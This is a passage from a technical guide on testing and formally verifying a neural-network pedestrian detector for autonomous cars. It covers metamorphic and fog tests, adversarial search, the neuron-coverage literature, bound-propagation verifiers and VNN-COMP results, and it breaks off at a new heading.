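Salako and Muhammad show that ignoring the type of failure can also make an assessor too optimistic. Their example is a monitor that can miss a danger or raise a false alarm. If the records give only the total number of failures, the assessor may calculate that a moderate number of clean runs will restore confidence after one failure. When they included the type, the required number of clean runs was up to 1,000 times higher in one scenario. If the assessor could not set a separate lower limit for each type, no number of clean runs was enough. Test records should therefore distinguish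 missed pedestrians from false alarms.

They also tested the assumption of independence. When the assessor had any doubt about it, confidence rose at first as failure-free runs accumulated, but eventually fell towards zero. A very long failure-free record could mean that the component is reliable, or that it has been working in easy conditions.

These calculations apply to one version of the component in one environment. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death in one city and then moves to another. If the assessor is 99% confident that the car will be at least as safe there, the car needs another 19 million miles without a death. If the assessor is 80% confident, it needs 170 million, more than it needed in the first city. The same figures apply if the car stays in the first city and the developer installs a new version of the software.

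## Testing the response to varied inputs

A held-out test with few examples of fog gives little information about how the detector performs in fog, even if the overall limit on its failure rate is low. Engineers therefore also change inputs on purpose and observe how the answers change. Ashmore and colleagues allow verification data to include examples that were picked for a particular purpose and would be out of place in the training set. Most of these tests find failures and their causes but do not give a failure rate, because the altered inputs do not occur in the same proportions as in real use.

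### Metamorphic testing

Metamorphic testing compares the answers to two related inputs, so nobody has to know the right answer to either. It makes direct use of the invariants in the partial specification:

1. Choose an invariant and write down its limits.
2. Apply the change to a set of seed images.
3. Run the detector on each original and its altered copy, and count the pairs with different answers.
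4. Look at those pairs, separate real failures from false alarms, and find the causes.

Suppose the team takes 2,000 unlabelled images from the production camera, then mirrors each one, darkens it by 30%, and shifts it sideways by 5% of its width to imitate a slightly misaligned camera.

| Change | Pairs | Different answers | False alarms | Real failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | 2,000 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
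| Darken | 2,000 | 90 | 8 | 82 |
| Shift | 2,000 | 70 | 52 | 18 |

In 52 of the shifted pairs, the shift pushed a pedestrian at the edge of the picture out of view, so the detector was right to answer "yes" before the shift and "no" after it. Excluding these pairs lowers the share of shifted images with a problem from 3.5% to 0.9%. The 8 false alarms among the darkened images show people in shadow so deep that the reviewers could no longer see them either.

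The shift also hides failures. Suppose it removed the pedestrian from 60 images, and the detector changed its answer for 52 but wrongly kept saying "yes" for the other 8. The answers before and after the shift agree for those 8, so they count as passes and nobody looks at them. The precondition that the whole figure stays in the frame would solve both problems, but the team can't rely on the detector to apply it, because the detector gives no position for the people it misses.

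More generally, an invariant cannot expose a detector that is wrong twice in the same way. One that answers "yes" to every image passes all three tests without a single disagreement. The remedy is to add changes that should alter the answer. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025) mentions tests of camera systems that insert objects into background images. If an engineer pastes a pedestrian into an empty street, the answer has to change from "no" to "yes". (Pasted figures often have hard edges and no shadow, and the detector may react to those instead.)

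To find causes, the team should compare the failures with all the seed images. Suppose 60 of the 82 people the detector missed in the darkened images wear dark clothes. Whether that is significant depends on how many pedestrians in the full set wear them. If 30% do, the team would expect about 25 of the 82. It can then lighten only the clothes in those 60 images and see whether the detector finds the person again.

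When there are thousands of failures, a program can do the first sorting. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) groups misclassified images by their visual features and by the wrong label the model gave them, then checks some of the groups by retraining. The model is retrained with 85% of a group's images added to its training data, then tested on the remaining 15%. If it does much better on those than before, it probably misclassified the group's images for a common reason.

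Engineers have used metamorphic testing on driving and flying systems for years. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) describes DeepTest, which changed the lighting and weather in road images to look for inconsistent behaviour. It also describes drone simulations in which Lindvall and colleagues varied the geometry and surroundings and found collisions and perception failures. Outputs such as steering angles almost never match exactly, so the test needs a tolerance. The team should set this tolerance before seeing the results, based on how far the car may drift in its lane.

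### Fog, blur and contrast

A corruption test applies an artificial defect to labelled images at several strengths and measures the miss rate at each. The labels stay valid as long as a person is visible, so the test mainly requires computing time.

The quality of the imitation matters a great deal. In a standard model of fog, the brightness that reaches the camera from an object at distance d is:

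J × e^(−βd) + A × (1 − e^(−βd))

J is the object's brightness in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, and β is its density. Visibility is commonly defined as the distance at which contrast falls to 5%, so a visibility of 100 metres means β is about 0.03 per metre. A pedestrian 10 metres away then keeps 74% of their contrast, and one 50 metres away keeps 22%. A crude filter that blends the whole image with grey reduces both pedestrians' contrast by the same proportion, so it makes the near one too hard to see or the far one too easy to see.

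Suppose the better filter gives these results for 1,000 pedestrians:

| Visibility | Pedestrians missed |
|---|---|
| Clear | 10 |
| 200 metres | 12 |
| 100 metres | 35 |
| 50 metres | 220 |

If the car may drive itself only when visibility is at least 100 metres, the relevant figure is 3.5%. The 8.9% average over the three fog levels is of little use, but the 50-metre result is a reason to check that the car hands over control in time.

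Passing a test with artificial fog shows that the detector tolerates that fog at the strength tested. Real fog also wets the lens and scatters light from headlamps. Passing a blur test gives no assurance about fog. The artificial-fog result especially overstates performance in real fog if the team used the same filter to make extra training images, because the detector has learned to cope with that filter. Testing on a small set of real foggy images, kept out of training, would reveal this.

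In *Verification of the learned model*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson ask for tests that correspond to conditions in the system's use. For an autonomous car, they consider robustness to changes in the weather more meaningful than robustness to image contrast. A contrast test is still worthwhile if the team can connect each contrast level to a real condition, such as driving into low sun.

### Searching for failures

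The tests described so far apply changes that an engineer chose in advance. A search program instead selects the next change using the results of earlier runs.

#### In a simulator

The program gives each scene a score that falls as the situation gets more dangerous, such as the distance between the car and the pedestrian when the car stops. It runs a batch of random scenes, keeps those with the lowest scores, changes them slightly and runs them again. Random testing alone is as slow at finding rare failures as ordinary driving is at finding rare conditions. This guided search may need far fewer runs, provided the score falls gradually as the settings approach a failure. If the detector fails suddenly, for one coat colour but no similar ones, the search does no better than random testing.

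Some crashes in automatically generated test scenarios will be unavoidable. A car at 36 kilometres per hour needs about 7 metres to stop under hard braking, so it cannot stop in time for a pedestrian who steps out 5 metres ahead, however good its detector is. According to *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, Han and Zhou used metamorphic relations to pick out the genuine faults from such scenarios. One plausible relation for the braking function is that moving the pedestrian further away should never turn a safe stop into a collision.

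Building a simulator that contains the relevant hazards is expensive, and the search then takes thousands of runs. If it finds no failures, the team knows only that this search found none in the simulated world in that many runs. If it finds 300 collisions in 1,000 runs, that doesn't mean the failure rate is 30%, because the program is designed to concentrate its runs near the first collisions it finds. Many of the 300 may also be small variations on one event.

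#### Adversarial search

An adversarial search looks for a very small change to an image that makes the model's answer wrong. *DeepGauge* (2018), a paper on testing neural networks, gives the formula for one of the simplest methods:

x* = x + ε × sign(∇J)

J measures how wrong the model's answer is, and its gradient ∇J gives the direction in which each pixel must change to increase J. The method changes every pixel by the same small amount, ε, in that direction. Stronger methods repeat this in smaller steps and recalculate the gradient each time.

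Random noise is a poor substitute for worst-case changes to an image. Suppose each pixel in a 10,000-pixel image moves the detector's score by 0.001 per brightness level. Changing every pixel by two levels in its worst direction moves the score by 20 (10,000 × 2 × 0.001). If the directions are random, the effects mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.2. A detector can therefore pass many noise tests and still fail on an image that looks the same to a person.

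The search needs access to the model's weights and between one and several hundred calculations per image, which is little effort by the standards of vehicle testing. A pass is weak evidence, since a stronger method may find a failure on the same image. In some models, the gradient provides no useful direction for the search even though there are failures close by. Ruling out failures requires a proof that covers the whole neighbourhood of the image.

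A failure found by this search matters most if an attacker can influence the input, because ten thousand pixels will not all change in their worst directions by accident. A realistic attacker would print a pattern on a coat or a sticker. The team can imitate this by letting the search change only the part of the picture that the coat or sticker covers, then printing the resulting pattern and filming it.

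### New places and sensors

A low error rate on familiar data gives little idea of the error rate on new data, even when the new data come from the same source. Two of the networks in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* had error rates of about 11.6% on test images from the same source as their training images. On the training images themselves, the network that read house numbers was wrong 0.2% of the time and the one that recognised clothes was wrong 9.4% of the time.

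If a test in a new town gives a worse result, the team should work out how much of the difference comes from the mix of conditions. Suppose the detector misses 0.5% of pedestrians by day and 4% at night in its home town, where 10% of encounters happen at night, so it misses 0.85% overall. In the new town, 40% of encounters happen at night and it misses 2.9% overall. At the home-town rates, that mix would give 1.9% (0.6 × 0.5% + 0.4 × 4%). The remaining percentage point comes from something the split between day and night does not capture, perhaps dimmer street lamps or different clothing.

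For a new camera, the cleanest test is to mount it beside the old one and record the same streets with both at once. The people and the weather are then the same in both recordings, so a difference in the miss rate comes from the cameras and their positions.

These test sets cost more per image than the other tests here because they need new driving and new labels. They also provide the most direct evidence, but only about the places they cover. If ten randomly chosen towns all pass, the 95% upper limit on the share of towns that would fail is still 26%, no matter how many images came from each town. A team that wants to sell the car throughout a country therefore learns more from a modest test across thirty towns than from a very large test across three.

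### Neuron coverage

With all of these methods, the team still does not know when it has tested enough. Programmers have long used code coverage as a partial answer, because a test suite cannot reveal a fault in a line of code it never runs. Researchers hoped that a similar measure would work inside a neural network.

#### DeepXplore and DeepGauge

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, introduced neuron coverage. A neuron is a small calculating unit in the network, and it counts as covered if its output exceeds a threshold t for at least one test input:

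neuron coverage = number of neurons covered ÷ total number of neurons

Ten random inputs ran every line of code in each model tested but activated at most about a third of the neurons, which is a good reason to look for a measure other than code coverage.

DeepXplore starts with an input on which several independently trained models agree. It then uses gradients to change the input so as to increase:

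(other models' scores for the original answer) − λ₁ × (one model's score for it) + λ₂ × (output of an inactive neuron)

The first two terms push the models toward different outputs, and the third raises coverage. If the models disagree, at least one must be wrong, so nobody has to label the new input to detect an error. Pei and colleagues restricted the changes to plausible ones, such as brighter or darker light and small black rectangles that imitate dirt on the lens.

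DeepXplore tested 15 models on five data sets. From 2,000 starting images, it found between 1,720 and 1,930 disagreements for each of three driving networks. One of these networks correctly steered left in an original image but steered right, into the guardrail, in a slightly darker version. The method cannot detect an error that all the models make, such as missing the same pedestrian.

The evidence for the coverage term itself was much weaker. In three trials on handwritten digits, adding the term raised coverage by just over one percentage point and reduced disagreements by 10% to 14%. Pei and colleagues considered this worthwhile because the new images were more diverse. But they measured diversity as the distance between each new image and its starting image, and images all brightened by the same large amount would score well on that measure.

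*DeepGauge* proposes finer coverage measures. It records the lowest and highest output of each neuron on the training data and divides that range into k equal sections. K-multisection coverage is the share of these sections, across all neurons, that the tests reach. If a neuron's range is 0 to 10, k is 5 and the test outputs are 1, 1.5 and 7, the tests cover two of the five sections, or 40%. Neuron boundary coverage counts outputs outside the training range, which *DeepGauge* treats as corner cases. An output of 12 would cover the corner case above this neuron's range.

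The main experiment in DeepGauge added adversarial images to the test sets. For one digit-reading network, this raised 10,000-section coverage from 39.7% to 52.3% and boundary coverage from 9.1% to 16.2%. DeepGauge presents this as a sign that higher coverage may help to reveal defects. However, the additions doubled the test set from 10,000 to 20,000 images, and extra images can never lower these measures. The experiment did not test the effect of adding 10,000 ordinary images instead, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the adversarial changes.

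#### Whether coverage predicts faults

Later studies mostly found that it does not. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the earlier successes came from the adversarial search and had little to do with coverage. Adversarial images appeared throughout the finely divided space that the measures define, while natural images were very sparse in it.

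Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested neuron coverage on a large scale. They added a term to two adversarial methods to increase coverage, and generated 2,095 test suites for eight networks. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and attack success, while 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural, with 44 negative results out of 64. They warn against making coverage the goal of test generation, though they do not call it useless.

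Other measures did no better. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) reported a correlation of −0.54 across 200 test sets between a more elaborate measure, Sign-Sign Coverage, and the share of adversarial images in each set. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compared whole models and found weak negative correlations between neuron coverage and one measure of robustness.

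Adversarial images don't represent the faults that matter on a road well, so the results for natural images are more relevant. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* counted each group of similar mistakes as one fault. For six combinations of model and data, it drew 60 random test sets of each of five sizes and checked whether sets with higher coverage revealed more faults. Across seven coverage measures, only 18 of the 210 correlations were positive and statistically significant, compared with about five expected by chance.

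The same study had much better results with geometric diversity, which can be calculated without access to the model. A separate network turns each image into a list of visual features, and the measure is roughly the volume that these lists span. Near-duplicates add almost nothing to it. All 30 correlations with the number of faults were positive and significant, though most were only around 0.3. The features used to measure diversity also defined the faults, so some of the correlation may come from this overlap, but a check on two of the six combinations found no sign of this.

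A simple explanation for the weakness of neuron coverage is that inputs of the same class tend to activate many of the same neurons. Pei and colleagues found that two digits of the same class shared 74 of about 84 active neurons on average, while digits of different classes shared 46. They took this as support for coverage, because different neurons seemed to correspond to different rules. *NCCR* (2025) describes a similar pattern but concludes that raising coverage blindly is unreasonable. A team testing a pedestrian detector needs to know whether its tests include enough different kinds of pedestrian, and coverage may not show this if images within one class activate much the same neurons.

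#### Newer proposals

Some researchers have tried to count only the parts of the network that matter for the answer. Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020), in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, proposed a measure that concentrates on important neurons and reported good results. The 2021 diversity study had to leave this measure out because of software errors that the measure's developers had not resolved. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports that test sets covering more "critical pathways" through a network had more failed tests for every model examined. This result is encouraging for finding failures, but a team cannot use it to decide when to stop testing.

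*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) found coverage-driven methods less effective than gradient-based ones, but retraining on the gradient-based images did not repair the defects that the coverage-driven images had exposed. Coverage-driven methods may therefore be useful as an additional source of test images.

In 2023 Yuan and colleagues proposed a measure called Neural Coverage, or NLC, which drops thresholds and sections. It adds up how much the neurons' outputs vary, separately and together. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) show a basic problem with this measure, that adding tests can lower the score. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger test set cannot be worse.

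Yuan and colleagues avoid such drops by ignoring any test that would lower the score, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. In this example, the score is 100 if the tens come first and 62.5 if the fives do. When Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets, the score varied by up to 10.4%. NLC also has no maximum, so it provides no stopping point for testing.

Kim and colleagues recommend judging coverage measures by their response to deliberately planted faults. They made 101 variants of an image classifier with faults in their design or training. The ordinary test set exposed 44 of them. A version of the test set with small adversarial changes that did not change the original model's answers exposed 46. The difference is too small to justify preferring either set, but the result undermines Yuan and colleagues' assumption that the altered set must be weaker.

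An assessor should not accept a neuron coverage figure as evidence that testing has found most of the faults. Coverage of the weather, light and kinds of pedestrian in the operating domain is much more clearly related to the hazards.

### Checking the reason for a pass

A detector can give the right answer for a bad reason. If most pedestrians in the data are on marked crossings, it may have learned to respond partly to the stripes. The team can check by comparing images with and without each of the two. Suppose the detector answers "yes" to these shares of images:

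| | Marked crossing | No crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Person present | 99% | 91% |
| No person | 12% | 1% |

The stripes of a crossing make the detector more likely to report a pedestrian, whether or not one is there. If 90% of the pedestrians in a test set were on crossings, the detector would find 98.2% of all the pedestrians in the set, and the team might never notice that it misses 9% of those elsewhere.

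Real images are best for all four cells, but the team can create some by erasing people from photographs and filling in the background. It then needs a control, because the detector may react to the filled patch. Erasing a patch of the same size that contains no person should leave the detector's output unchanged.

Explanation methods can help the team choose which comparisons to make. A common type produces a heat map of the parts of an image that most influence the answer. One way to make the map is to cover a small square of the image, record how far the detector's score falls, and repeat this for every position. If the hottest region is the stripes, the team has a good reason to fill in the table above.

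A heat map centred on the pedestrian is much weaker evidence. It shows where the relevant pixels are but not what the detector responds to there, which might be a bright jacket. The map can also miss important features. If either a head or a pair of legs is enough for the detector, covering only one of them changes nothing, so neither appears on the map. A useful check is to replace the model's weights with random numbers and redraw the map. If the map looks much the same, it cannot explain what the model has learned.

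There is little established practice for combining such explanations with other evidence. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, reviewed 217 papers and found that researchers mostly studied explainability, robustness and verification separately, with little variety in data sets and model types.

### Choosing tests for a hazard

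The choice of test should start from how the detector might contribute to the hazard. Testers can then use a test that needs few resources to look for failures, and a more resource-intensive one to provide evidence for the safety case.

| Possible cause of a missed pedestrian | Test to start with | Evidence for the safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Fog that the operating domain allows | Distance-dependent fog filter at the permitted visibilities | Labelled encounters in real fog |
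| Camera knocked slightly out of line | Metamorphic test with small shifts and rotations, keeping the whole figure in view | Recordings from a deliberately misaligned camera |
| Rare sequence of events, such as a child running out from behind a van | Search in a simulator | Staged trials with dummies, including some cases that passed in simulation |
| Pattern designed by an attacker | Adversarial search limited to a coat or sticker | Printed patterns filmed by the production camera |
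| Move to a new town or camera | Small labelled sample, or paired recordings for a camera | Enough independent encounters for a separate limit on the miss rate |
| Reliance on crossings or other surroundings | Comparison of images with and without the person and the crossing | Real pedestrians away from crossings |

Before running each test, the team should set a pass threshold based on the hazard. After any retraining, the team needs new seed images, just as it would need a new held-out test set. When there are more candidate images than people can label, geometric diversity is a better-supported way to choose among them than neuron coverage.

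## Formally verifying the trained model

A formal proof can rule out failures near an image, whereas an adversarial search may miss them. A verifier is a program that attempts such a proof for a given model, set of inputs and property.

### The query and its possible answers

For the pedestrian detector, a typical query starts from a test image of a pedestrian. The verifier checks whether the detector could output "no" if each pixel were made lighter or darker by up to two brightness levels, in any combination. If no such change produces a "no", researchers call the detector locally robust around that image. Other queries cover much larger sets of inputs, such as every combination of speeds and distances that an aircraft might encounter.

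| Result | Usual output | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | "unsat" | No input in the set breaks the property |
| Counterexample | "sat" | The verifier found an input that breaks the property |
| Undecided | "unknown" or "timeout" | The property may be true or false |

"Unsat" is short for "unsatisfiable" and is the good result. Query files normally describe a counterexample, so "unsat" means that no input fits the description.

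A sound verifier never proves a false property, and a complete one always reaches an answer, given enough time. In *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, Urban and Miné (2021) treat soundness as a requirement for every formal method and explain that no tool can be fully automatic, handle every possible program and always reach the right answer, so designers must give up one of these. A complete verifier is possible for many neural networks because they have no loops and consist of very simple parts. But it may take too long to be practical, so an assessor will often see undecided queries and should count them as unproved.

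### A two-neuron example

Most of the networks in this field use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Consider a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and two neurons:

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

At most one of the two neurons is active at a time, so y is the distance between the inputs and can't exceed 1. Suppose the query is whether y is always at most 1.5.

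#### Interval bounds

The simplest form of bound propagation carries a lowest and highest possible value through the network, one layer at a time. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 1. The second neuron's output has the same bounds, so adding the two gives a y of at most 2.

This bound is correct but too loose to prove that y is at most 1.5, so the result is "unknown". For y to reach 2, the first neuron would need x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 while the second needed x1 = 0 and x2 = 1. Interval bounds treat the neurons separately and ignore that they share their inputs.

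#### Linear relaxation

A tighter method bounds each neuron with straight lines that still refer to the inputs. If z can range from a negative value l to a positive value u, the graph of ReLU lies on or below the line that joins its two ends:

ReLU(z) ≤ u × (z − l) ÷ (u − l)

Here l = −1 and u = 1, so each neuron's output is at most (z + 1) ÷ 2. Adding the two bounds gives:

y ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1) ÷ 2 + (x2 − x1 + 1) ÷ 2 = 1

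The inputs cancel, which proves the property.

Relaxation doesn't always work this well. Suppose the network has another output, m = (x1 + x2 + y) ÷ 2. Here m equals the larger of the two inputs, so it is also at most 1. Replacing y with its bound of 1 gives m ≤ (x1 + x2 + 1) ÷ 2, which can be as high as 1.5. A verifier that used only this relaxation could not prove that m is at most 1.2.

#### Branch and bound

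The remaining error arises because either neuron could be active, so the verifier can split the problem into two cases. If x1 is at least x2, the second neuron outputs 0 and the first outputs x1 − x2. Then y = x1 − x2 and m = x1, and both are at most 1. The other case is the same with x1 and x2 swapped. Every input belongs to at least one case, so both bounds hold everywhere.

| Largest possible value | Interval bounds | Linear relaxation | After the split | True maximum |
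|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| m | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |

A branch-and-bound verifier computes a bound, and if the bound is too loose to prove the property, it splits the problem and tries again on each part. It stops when it has proved the property for every part, found a counterexample or run out of time.

The verifier can also split the inputs instead of the neurons. Halving both input ranges gives four squares, and plain interval bounds show that y is at most 1 in each. This works well for networks with few inputs. Halving the range of every pixel in a 10,000-pixel image would give 2^10,000 pieces, so verifiers for image networks usually split on neurons.

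The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound. The output of a ReLU neuron with input z is at least α × z for any α between 0 and 1, and the program adjusts these slopes to get the tightest overall bound. The β refers to a method for including each split's conditions in the bound.

#### General-purpose solvers

Engineers can also translate the whole query for a general-purpose solver. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver receives a list of logical and arithmetic conditions and looks for values that satisfy all of them. For the example, the list would include y > 1.5 and, for each neuron with input z and output a:

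(z ≥ 0 and a = z) or (z ≤ 0 and a = 0)

The solver picks one option for each neuron and checks whether the resulting linear conditions are consistent. If they are not, it can record the conflicting choices and avoid that combination later. Once it has ruled out every combination, it has proved the property.

A mixed-integer programming solver maximises y directly. Each neuron gets a switch s that must be 0 or 1, with these conditions:

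a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u × s, a ≤ z − l × (1 − s)

The conditions force a = z when s = 1 and a = 0 when s = 0. If the solver lets s take any value between 0 and 1, the last two conditions combine into the straight-line bound from the linear relaxation. Such solvers typically start from that easier problem and then branch on the switch variables.

### Why exact verification is hard

A network with 300 ReLU neurons has 2^300, or about 10^90, combinations of active and inactive neurons. Verifiers can rule out most of them in large groups, but there is good reason to think no method will always be fast.

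The argument uses a standard problem in logic called 3-SAT. It consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", each with three terms, and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one neuron can check this clause:

ReLU(C − A − B)

Each clause neuron outputs 1 if its clause is false and 0 otherwise. Subtracting all these outputs from 1 gives the network's first output, which reaches 1 only if every clause is true. Network inputs can also take values such as 0.5, so two more neurons per variable compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero only if x is exactly 0 or 1. The query is whether any input makes the first output at least 1 and the sum of these differences zero.

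A verifier that always answered such queries quickly would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly. Nobody has found a fast method for 3-SAT, which is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for many other problems. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete too. This result concerns the hardest cases, and a particular pedestrian detector may be much easier to verify.

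### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

Katz and colleagues published that proof together with a verifier called Reluplex, which they tested on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype replaced a large lookup table with 45 neural networks, one for each combination of previous advisory (five possible) and time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values).

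Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. Its five inputs are the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

Reluplex extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems. It let neurons temporarily break the ReLU rule, repaired them one at a time, and split a neuron into two cases only when repeated repairs failed. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, including that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

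The original times ranged from seconds to days, and some queries did not finish. For example, Reluplex took about 50 hours to prove that one network advises "clear of conflict" for certain distant aircraft.

These networks remain a standard benchmark for verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 186 ACAS Xu queries with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three verifiers settled all of them, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. PyRAT, one of the three, took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds for each of the first 45 proofs, excluding startup time. Some of the improvement comes from faster hardware. About a quarter of the queries had counterexamples, which shows that networks with good average performance can break simple rules.

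### What current verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP has run every year since 2020. The organisers run all the tools on machines of equal cost, give 10 points for each correct answer and deduct 150 for each incorrect one. In 2026 the main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries. α,β-CROWN won, settling 3,164 of them (94%), and Vibecheck came second with 3,108.

| Model | Parameters | Property | Result for α,β-CROWN in 2026 |
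|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor of remaining life for aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | Limits on the output when sensor readings change, among others | 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples for 62 queries |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same answer when every pixel may change by one level | 123 proofs for 200 queries |
| Traffic sign classifiers with two-valued weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Same answer when pixels may change by 1 to 15 levels | 36 counterexamples and no proofs for 45 queries |
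| Residual networks for 100 kinds of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Same answer after small changes to the image | 127 proofs and 33 counterexamples for 200 queries |
| VGG16, a large image classifier | 138 million | Same answer after changes to between one pixel and the whole image | 18 proofs for 18 queries |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled every query on VGG16 but not on transformers about 2,000 times smaller. The number of neurons that could be either active or inactive within the region matters more, since the verifier may need to split on each one. One benchmark rewrites existing networks to contain more of these neurons while computing exactly the same function, which makes the queries harder.

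The model closest to a pedestrian detector is a cut-down version of the object detector YOLOv2 that takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. The property to be verified is that at least one box still identifies the object after small changes to the image. α,β-CROWN proved this for 66 of the 72 queries. The benchmark uses a much smaller network in place of the main part of YOLOv2 to make verification easier, so the result does not carry over to a full-sized detector.

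The traffic sign results are less encouraging. The three classifiers are 82% to 96% accurate on German signs, but no verifier proved any query, and most of the queries were false.

The overall figure of 94% also needs careful interpretation, because a third of the queries concern two tiny sentence classifiers and the α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks. Teams may also tune their tools to particular benchmarks. Progress from year to year is still clear. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that α,β-CROWN settled 129 of 200 queries on the residual networks in the table. In 2026, the tool settled 160.

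A team new to verification can begin with much simpler methods. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry in the 2026 competition, searches for counterexamples with a standard adversarial method and then tries linear relaxation without splitting. It settled 46% of the queries. It makes sense to settle the easy queries this way before spending hours of computing time on the others.

#### Training a model for verification

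If too many queries remain undecided, the developers can change the training instead of the verifier. Certified training optimizes the network for tight bounds around each training image as well as for correct answers. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved local robustness.

Ladner and colleagues describe six such networks, each checked on 10,000 test images. One, which sorts small pictures into ten classes, classified 8,354 images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved robustness to changes of two brightness levels for 6,604 of these. Another 658 queries timed out after 1,000 seconds each, which leaves about 1,090 correctly classified images with a counterexample nearby.

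A similar network trained for changes of eight levels had 57% accuracy and 35% certified accuracy. Ordinary training gives well over 90% accuracy on the same pictures. In a pedestrian detector, the loss of accuracy could cause far more missed pedestrians than the added robustness prevents, so the team has to compare how each affects the hazard.

### Decision trees and random forests

Some learned components are decision trees rather than neural networks. A decision tree applies a series of simple tests to the input, such as whether the speed is above 30 kilometres per hour, and gives a fixed output at the end of each path. The inputs that reach a given end point, or leaf, form a box. To verify a tree with 200 leaves, a program finds which boxes overlap the region in the query and checks whether their outputs satisfy the property. This gives an exact answer almost instantly.

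A random forest combines the outputs of many trees, so it has a milder form of the problem with the two neurons. Suppose tree A outputs 2 for speeds up to 30 and 0 above that, while tree B outputs 1 for speeds up to 40 and 3 above that. Adding the two highest outputs gives 5, but the true maximum is 3 because no speed is both at most 30 and above 40.

A collection of 100 trees with 200 leaves each has 200^100 combinations of leaves, and verifying large collections of trees is also NP-complete. It is often easier in practice because most combinations are impossible, which a program can detect by comparing the edges of the boxes, and because each leaf has a constant output, so there is no curve to approximate.

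Trees suit components with a small number of meaningful inputs, such as speed, distance and temperature. They work badly on raw camera images, so they are not an option for the pedestrian detector itself. A team could use one for a later decision, such as whether to brake given the detector's output and the radar reading. According to Urban and Miné, most research on verifying machine learning concerns neural networks, although their review also covers methods for trees.

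### How a proof can mislead

#### The property requires too little

A proof of robustness, like a metamorphic test, cannot expose a detector that always answers "yes". A property can also cover much less than its description suggests. The 50-hour proof for ACAS Xu covers relative headings within a range of only 0.005 radians, about 0.3 degrees out of 360, although it sounds as if it applies to any distant aircraft.

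In the worst case, the region is empty. If an engineer mistypes a limit and requires a distance of at least 300 metres and at most 30, no input satisfies the condition, and a verifier will correctly report "unsat" within moments. It is just as easy to mix up the direction of a score, since ACAS Xu selects the output with the lowest score and most classifiers select the one with the highest.

Three checks catch most of these mistakes, though none of them solves the grounding problem. The team can confirm that known inputs fall inside the region, and can plant a fault in the model to see whether the verifier finds it. Someone who did not write the query should also translate the query file back into plain language and compare the result with the safety requirement.

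#### The neighbourhoods are small

One VNN-COMP benchmark concerns slight movements of a robot's camera. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of its 100 queries, 93 of them with proofs, but the movements seem much smaller than those of a camera that shifts in its mounting. Ladner and colleagues give examples of a hundredth of a millimetre and 0.00025 degrees. A knock that turned a car's camera by one degree would turn it 4,000 times as far as the rotation in their example.

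The same difficulty affects robustness to pixel changes. When a car moves for a tenth of a second, many pixels change by more than two levels, so the next frame almost certainly lies outside the region the verifier covered. Even proving robustness around every test image would not cover any image the car is likely to record.

Proofs for individual images can still support a statistical claim. Suppose a team picks 1,000 independent images from the operating domain and proves robustness for 940 of them. The team can then say, with 95% confidence, that the same method would prove robustness for at least about 92.6% of all images from that domain. This claim depends on the same sampling assumptions as an ordinary test, and it doesn't show that the model's answers are correct.

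#### Computers round their numbers

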